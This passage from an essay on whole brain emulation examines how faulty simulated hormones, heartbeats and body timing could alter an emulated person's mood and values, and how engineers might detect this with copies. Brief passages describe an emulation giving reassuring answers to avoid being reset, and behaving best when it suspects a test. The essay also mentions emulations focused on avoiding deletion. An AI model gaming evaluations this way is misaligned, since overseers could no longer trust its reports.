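| Cortisol pulses removed | 5 days to 6 weeks | Lower mood or more fatigue in some comparisons | Not measured | Not tested directly |
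| Testosterone raised by 60% to 80% | About an hour | No loss of empathy in separate trials | No effect on generosity, trust or risk-taking | Nothing to reverse |
| Heart slowed with propranolol | One dose | None reported | Harmful acts judged less acceptable (small study) | Not measured |
| Heart sped up (mice) | During the task | More anxiety, but only when there was a risk | Not applicable | Silencing part of the insula prevented it |
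| Sleep lost entirely | 18 to 110 hours | Positive mood down 0.86 standard deviations, anxiety up 0.63 | Less willing to help after one night, by about 0.5 | Usually complete after a few long nights |
| Varied sensation removed (isolation cubicle) | Up to 6 days | Childish emotional responses, hallucinations | Not measured | Within about a day |
| Monotony and confinement (polar winter) | Up to 14 months | Low mood and quarrels | Not measured | Brain shrinkage partly reversed after 5 months |

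None of these studies combined a change lasting years, a controlled comparison and a good measure of values. An emulation's designers would need a study with all three.

### Where patients and experiments disagree

The clearest disagreement is about testosterone. Losing it is linked to depression, but a large extra dose had no detectable effect on how men treated strangers. Both results could be right, because the studies measured different things over very different lengths of time.

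The way hormones bind to receptors may also help explain why removing testosterone seems to have a larger effect than adding it. Suppose, as an invented example, that testosterone occupies half of its receptors at a quarter of its normal level. By the formula used earlier for cortisol, it would occupy 80% of them at the normal level. Raising the level by 70% would increase occupancy only to 87%, while cutting the level to a twentieth of normal would reduce occupancy to 17%. If real testosterone receptors are nearly that full, a body simulator could supply too much of the hormone with little effect, but supplying none would do real harm. This wouldn't hold for every hormone, since some cortisol receptors are normally half empty.

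The strong emotions of people with spinal injuries are easier to reconcile with the timidity of the mice because the patients had lost only some of the signals from their bodies, while the mice received a false one.

Adaptation is harder to assess because the studies of spinal injury did not follow patients from the first days after injury, when they would have adapted least. The best evidence of adaptation comes from the patients on pulsing cortisol pumps, whose mood was worse at first and better later.

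The two main studies of emotion after spinal injury reached opposite conclusions partly because the researchers asked their questions differently. There is little evidence that patients' values change, mostly because researchers have rarely tested for it. When experimenters tested something close to values, they sometimes found a change within hours or days, such as in willingness to help after a sleepless night, though usually in small samples.

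### Why patients may be a poor guide

The patients' remaining channels may have made up for the lost ones, but an emulation could lose all of them at once. Suppose the brain judges how frightened the body is from its own expectation and three signals, such as those from the heart, the gut and the skin, and each of these four sources alone has an uncertainty (standard deviation) of 1. Combining them with the weighted average described earlier reduces the uncertainty to 0.50. Losing one signal raises it to 0.58, losing a second raises it to 0.71, and losing the third returns it to 1. The third loss adds more uncertainty (0.29) than the first two together (0.21).

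Several signals could also be wrong in the same way. If a patient's heart races for no reason, her breathing and surroundings may contradict it, and her brain can learn to discount the signal from her heart. But a single bug could hold an emulated woman's heart rate, breathing and adrenaline at their resting values. All three would then indicate calm while someone was threatening her, and her brain would have little reason to distrust any of them.

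Software faults are often more regular than bodily ones. A constant fault is easier to adapt to, and engineers who found one could correct it in every copy. But until they did, the emulated person would have no break from it, whereas sleep-deprived and isolated volunteers recovered once the deprivation or isolation ended.

Whether an emulation could adapt would depend on how well its engineers had simulated plasticity, the brain's ability to change its connections. Carboncopies' *How Could Whole Brain Emulation Affect Us?* predicts that emulated brains would stay as malleable as biological ones, which would let them adjust to virtual or robotic bodies. If the engineers fixed the connections, the emulated woman would react to a missing heartbeat on her thousandth day as she had on her first. The fault also could not change her permanently, so repairing it should restore her old temperament.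 The short experiments would be a better guide to her reactions than the long-term patients, who would be more informative about an emulation that could learn. Engineers who tested her with learning switched off, perhaps to save computing power, would see neither the adaptation nor the lasting damage.

An emulation might also live for a very long subjective time, since at a thousand times real speed it would experience a century in a little over five weeks. The economist Robin Hanson suggested in 1994 that uploads might go mad "in some now unknown way" after a few hundred or thousand subjective years, or gradually lose the ability to learn. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he argued that a mind becomes inflexible as it adapts to a particular environment, so that within a few subjective centuries it could no longer compete with younger ones. An old emulation might therefore have trouble adjusting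 even to a corrected body.

Hanson also expects most emulations to be short-lived copies that begin work in the morning and end when the task is done. This would limit the harm from bodily faults that act slowly. If every copy started from the same healthy saved state and ran for one day, constant cortisol would have only a day to act on each. But nothing a copy learned would last beyond that day, and the owners would have to be willing to end a copy every evening.

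### A fast brain with a slow body

An emulated brain needs a simulated body that runs at the same speed as the brain. If the brain model ran 1,000 times faster than real time while the body model ran in real time, every bodily process would seem to the emulated person to take 1,000 times longer.

| Bodily event | Clock time | Subjective time |
|---|---|---|
| Interval between heartbeats | 1 second | 17 minutes |
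| Interval between breaths | 4 seconds | 67 minutes |
| Cortisol's peak after a fright | 20 to 30 minutes | 2 to 3 weeks |
| Interval between cortisol pulses | 1 hour | 6 weeks |
| Daily hormone cycle | 24 hours | 2.7 years |
| Menstrual cycle | 28 days | 77 years |

A rise in blood pressure that takes a tenth of a second would last 100 subjective seconds, so the emulated woman might feel each heartbeat as a gradual swelling, or not feel it at all. If she had an argument on Monday, her cortisol would peak two or three subjective weeks later, when she might have made up with the other person and not know why she felt tense. According to predictive theories of emotion, her brain would look for the cause of the tension in whatever was happening at the time.

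A brain model that ran too slowly would have the opposite problem. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom found that most large brain simulations ran 100 to 1,000 times slower than biology. If the woman's brain ran at a hundredth of normal speed while her body ran in real time, her heart would seem to her to beat 100 times a second, and her daily hormone cycle would seem to take 14 minutes.

If the body is software, the solution is to run the brain and body models from the same clock. Sandberg and Bostrom assumed that engineers would slow the simulated environment to match a slow emulation. Speeding up the body to match a fast emulation should also be feasible, because they expected the body and its surroundings to need only a small fraction of the brain's computing power. A badly timed change of speed could still cause trouble. If the brain jumped to 1,000 times real speed one second before the body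 did, the woman would experience about 17 minutes with almost no heartbeat.

Physical bodies are harder to speed up. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) proposed making them smaller, because small limbs can move faster. He calculated that a humanoid body about 7 millimetres tall could keep up with a brain running 260 times faster than normal. He imagined tiny houses and trees under an artificial sun that would rise and set 260 times a day. This would suit the brain's daily clock, whereas natural nights would last more than four subjective months. But a tiny robot has no glands, so software would still have to supply its hormones at the right speed.

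### Random drift and a moving set point

Over a long subjective life, small changes in personality could add up even if the body worked perfectly. Suppose that random events shift a trait by about 0.1 standard deviations a year, sometimes up and sometimes down. If nothing draws the trait back, the spread of possible outcomes after *t* years is:

*spread = 0.1 × √t*

After 100 years the spread is 1.0, so about a third of emulations would have moved by more than a full standard deviation.

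Now suppose that each person has a set point, a level to which the trait tends to return, and that the trait closes the gap at a rate of 0.1 a year. The spread then becomes:

*spread = 0.1 × √((1 − e^(−0.2t)) / 0.2)*

This levels off near 0.22. Only about one emulation in 40 would be more than half a standard deviation from its set point at any given time, even after thousands of years.

A faulty bodily signal could move the set point itself. A woman whose simulated body never produced the hormones that normally accompany comfort might settle at a higher level of neuroticism, for example. If the fault raised her set point by 0.5, her average score would move towards the new level at the same rate of 0.1 a year:

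*average change = 0.5 × (1 − e^(−0.1t))*

| Subjective years | Spread, no set point | Spread, with a set point | Average change if the set point rises by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 3.16 | 0.22 | 0.50 |

If the signal were faulty, the pull that protects a trait from random drift would move it to the wrong level and hold it there, and a stronger pull would move it there sooner. After one year the change would be half the size of the ordinary random variation, so an early test would probably miss it. Once the signal was repaired, half of the change would take about seven years to reverse, so a retest after a few months could make reversible damage look permanent.

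The figures are invented, and nobody has measured how strongly personality returns to a set point over a century. Set points also move in healthy people, since emotional stability normally rises with age. If a bad signal changes personality, part of the change might disappear within days, as a mood does. The calculation applies to the part that fades more slowly because habits and relationships maintain it.

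Saving copies would help against random drift. Hanson expects emulations to be able to afford a saved copy at least every five subjective minutes, so an emulated person who disliked what she had become could restart from an earlier copy. But if a faulty body had caused the change, restarting in the same body would cause it again.

### Detecting a change with copies

Engineers could start many copies of an emulated woman from one saved state and change a single bodily signal in half of them. No human experiment can do this, because even identical twins have different histories. But copies of the same program with identical inputs would do exactly the same thing, so each copy would need slightly different experiences or random noise to give a separate result.

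They would still need many copies. Suppose they gave 50 copies the faulty signal from the example above and left 50 others alone. After ten subjective years, the two groups' average scores should differ by 0.32. Scores within each group would vary by about 0.45, if drift contributed 0.21 and errors in the questionnaire 0.4. The uncertainty in the difference between the averages would then be only 0.09, so the effect would be clear. With one copy in each group, the uncertainty would be 0.64, twice the size of the effect. Detecting a change of 0.2 would take about 80 copies in each group, compared with nearly 200 people in the human trial described earlier.

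The engineers could also use copies to study how faults combine, which they can't do with patients. With four channels, each either normal or faulty, there are 16 possible bodies, and they could test them all. But the results would apply mainly to her, since someone else might react differently.

Comparing copies shows whether a signal matters, but it can't show which copy is more like the original person. For that, the engineers would need records from before the scan, such as repeated questionnaires, laboratory tasks, blood samples and recordings of ordinary conversations. Tests given after the scan would need new but equivalent questions, because she would remember her old answers. The engineers would also have to keep some of the recordings out of the training data for any network that controls her face and voice. Otherwise they might end up testing the network rather than her, as with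 the worm-driven fly.

People who knew her could help if they didn't know which version they were talking to. Her husband could hold ten pairs of conversations, each with one copy in the standard body and one whose cortisol the engineers had altered, and say each time which seemed less like his wife. If he couldn't tell them apart, he would have about a 1% chance of picking the altered copy at least nine times. He would know that both were emulations, so that knowledge wouldn't bias his choice between them. The test might still miss changes that appear only under stress or after years together, and he might judge the calmer copy to be more like his wife because he preferred her.

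Her own reports would be the easiest evidence to collect but the least trustworthy, because she might not notice a change or might have reasons to hide it. If she knew that engineers reset the copies that gave worrying answers, she could learn to give reassuring ones. Hanson expects emulations to agree that others may sometimes place them in simulations they can't distinguish from reality. He thinks emulations in unusual situations would suspect a test and behave especially loyally and reliably. She might therefore behave best in the emergencies that engineers had designed to reveal a loss of patience or courage.

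The engineers could check her self-knowledge by showing the altered copies' letters to a copy with the correct signal. If that copy didn't recognise herself in the letters, while the altered copies insisted that nothing had changed, the altered copies would have missed something about themselves. Her judgement wouldn't be conclusive, though, since people are sometimes embarrassed by letters they wrote while healthy.

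### The ethics of making faulty copies

The experiment with 100 copies would create 500 subjective years of life in a body that the engineers suspected was harmful. No ethics committee would allow this with living volunteers, and using copies of a volunteer doesn't obviously make it more acceptable.

Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposed a principle of analogy for judging how people treat virtual animals. Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* quotes his example: if it is cruel to pinch a living mouse's tail, "the same cruel impulse is present" in pinching an emulated mouse's simulated tail. He also suggested giving virtual mice virtual painkillers, according to Gizmodo. Painkillers would relieve a mouse during an experiment on movement or memory, but they would defeat many of the experiments discussed here, because the engineers would be trying to measure distress, among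 other things.

If the copies had no experiences, the objection would mostly disappear. *Replication Ethics* (2017) notes that non-conscious emulations presumably have no ethical weight, then assumes that emulations are conscious and asks how much weight several emulations of one brain should have. The copies give separate results only if their lives differ. The more they differ, the weaker the possible argument that pain in 50 nearly identical copies is not 50 times as bad as pain in one.

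The woman could consent to the tests before her scan, and every copy would remember consenting. But a copy who had lived with constant anxiety for three years might want to withdraw, and a promise she remembers making before the scan seems a poor reason to refuse. If the engineers let distressed copies leave, those who stayed would be the ones the fault had harmed least, so the harm would look smaller than it was. The engineers could reduce this bias by counting each departure as a result.

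They would also have to decide what to do with the copies when the experiment ended. In his 1994 essay, Hanson suggested that some uploads would regard the loss of a short-lived copy as little worse than being too drunk to remember a party. That is plausible for a copy that has worked for an afternoon, but not for one that has lived for ten years and made friends. People who work on preserving bodies or brains for possible future revival also disagree about whether emulation would count as reviving anyone. McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025) surveyed 22 of them in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* and found them divided on this question, though they thought emulation was the method likely to arrive first.

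*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes a fictional company that builds an emulation called Emma from the scans of thousands of volunteers. When Emma makes choices the company dislikes, the company erases her memory, adjusts her parameters and tests her again. It finds that for many bureaucratic tasks she is most productive when she believes she has just woken from a nap and is starting work after a pleasant holiday. An engineer repairing a faulty cortisol model would also reset, adjust and test the emulation, but should aim to match the person's own records from before the scan. If the engineer aimed to satisfy the owners' preferences instead, the same procedure could remove a stubborn opinion as easily as a hormonal fault.

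Some tests would be easier to defend. Engineers could compare two cortisol models that both seemed reasonable, just as doctors may compare two treatments when nobody knows which is better. They could start with short runs, pause any copy whose distress passed an agreed limit, and leave deliberately bad signals out of tests on people. Testing nothing could also do harm, because thousands of copies might live with a fault that a small experiment would have found.

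### What writers on emulation expect

In an early essay, Hanson predicted that an upload with no connection to the world would probably go mad or attempt suicide, as would most early brain models that failed on details "like hormonal regulation of emotions". But he thought that even very crude fingers and eyes or ears might be enough for an upload to find life worth living and to write novels or do mathematics.

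The patient evidence supports the second prediction better than the first. The paralysed man who spelled one letter a minute still wanted soup and music, so some people can keep ordinary desires through a crude connection. Patients who lose a hormone become anxious or depressed more often than psychotic. But no patient has survived the loss of all hormonal regulation to describe it. People also hallucinate after days without sleep, which shows how badly a brain can malfunction when one basic process fails.

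Other writers are less worried. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018) describes it as hard to imagine that an emulated human brain would lack human emotions. It recommends that the first person uploaded be of a suitable age and have no physical brain trauma or mental disorder. These criteria are sensible, but they don't cover how the person responds to an altered body. Someone who had taken fixed doses of hormones for years and felt well might lose less in an early emulation than a healthier candidate whose cortisol had always pulsed normally.

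Carboncopies expects emulations to start with all the motivations, fears and biases of humans. It expects them to acquire new ones, through deliberate modification or ordinary learning, because they would no longer need food and would face different dangers. It suggests they would probably focus on avoiding the deletion or corruption of their data. On this view, a change in priorities is partly a reasonable response to a new situation, so an emulated woman who worried less about food and more about backups would not need to be repaired.

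In McKenzie and colleagues' survey of people who work on brain preservation, 17 of 21 respondents said that being able to trace the connections between neurons in enough samples would convince them that a brain had probably kept the information critical to personal identity and most long-term memories. Nine said the same of measurements that map molecules within the tissue. One respondent asked for the location, number and types of receptors on neurons, which would help predict how an emulated brain responded to hormones. The researchers acknowledge that people in the field are probably more optimistic than other scientists.

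### Which minds would get copied

Hanson argued that copying would soon change what most uploads were like, even if no individual changed, because the uploads copied most would quickly outnumber the rest. He expected wages to fall as copies competed for work, which would favor capable workers who valued life even when it was hard and who would accept the lowest pay. He thought investors would speed this up by lending to the few people with "the most extreme and pliable values".

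The same reasoning applies to altered bodies. If early body simulators were poor, some people would become miserable or unreliable in them and others would hardly mind. Owners would make more copies of the second group. If 1% of uploads tolerated the available body well and left twice as many copies as the others in each round, they would be a majority after seven rounds and more than 99% of the population after fourteen.

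By then, nearly every emulation would report feeling fine, although the simulated body would not have improved. The same kind of selection may have affected the surveys of locked-in patients. Among emulations, it could also change the population's values. People who hardly miss a racing heart may be unusually calm, which would be harmless, or they may never have felt much when others were frightened. Hanson predicts that the most copied emulations would tend to be agreeable, conscientious and low in neuroticism, because such people are more productive. Selecting for these traits would favour calm people, but a person can be agreeable at work and still lack strong feelings for others.

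Hanson doubted that anyone would need to alter minds to get this result. He noted in 1994 that investors might use the equivalent of drugs or even torture, and rerun such experiments from identical starting points, but said he didn't advocate this. He suspected that ordinary human values were already varied and flexible enough. Choosing among existing people would achieve most of this result without breaking any rule against changing someone's mind.

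The argument assumes that people can emulate brains before they can build AI that does human work as well and as cheaply, which looks much less likely now than it did in 1994. If AI did most of the work, wages would not determine which emulations multiplied. Owners could also improve the body simulator instead of selecting tolerant people, and that might be cheaper once someone understood the fault.

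Some selection would remain, because someone would have to decide which emulations to keep running. An owner would tend to keep those who coped well and pause those who suffered, so the emulations still running would be the people the body simulator suited best. A fair assessment of the simulator would have to count everyone the engineers had scanned, including people whose emulations were no longer running.
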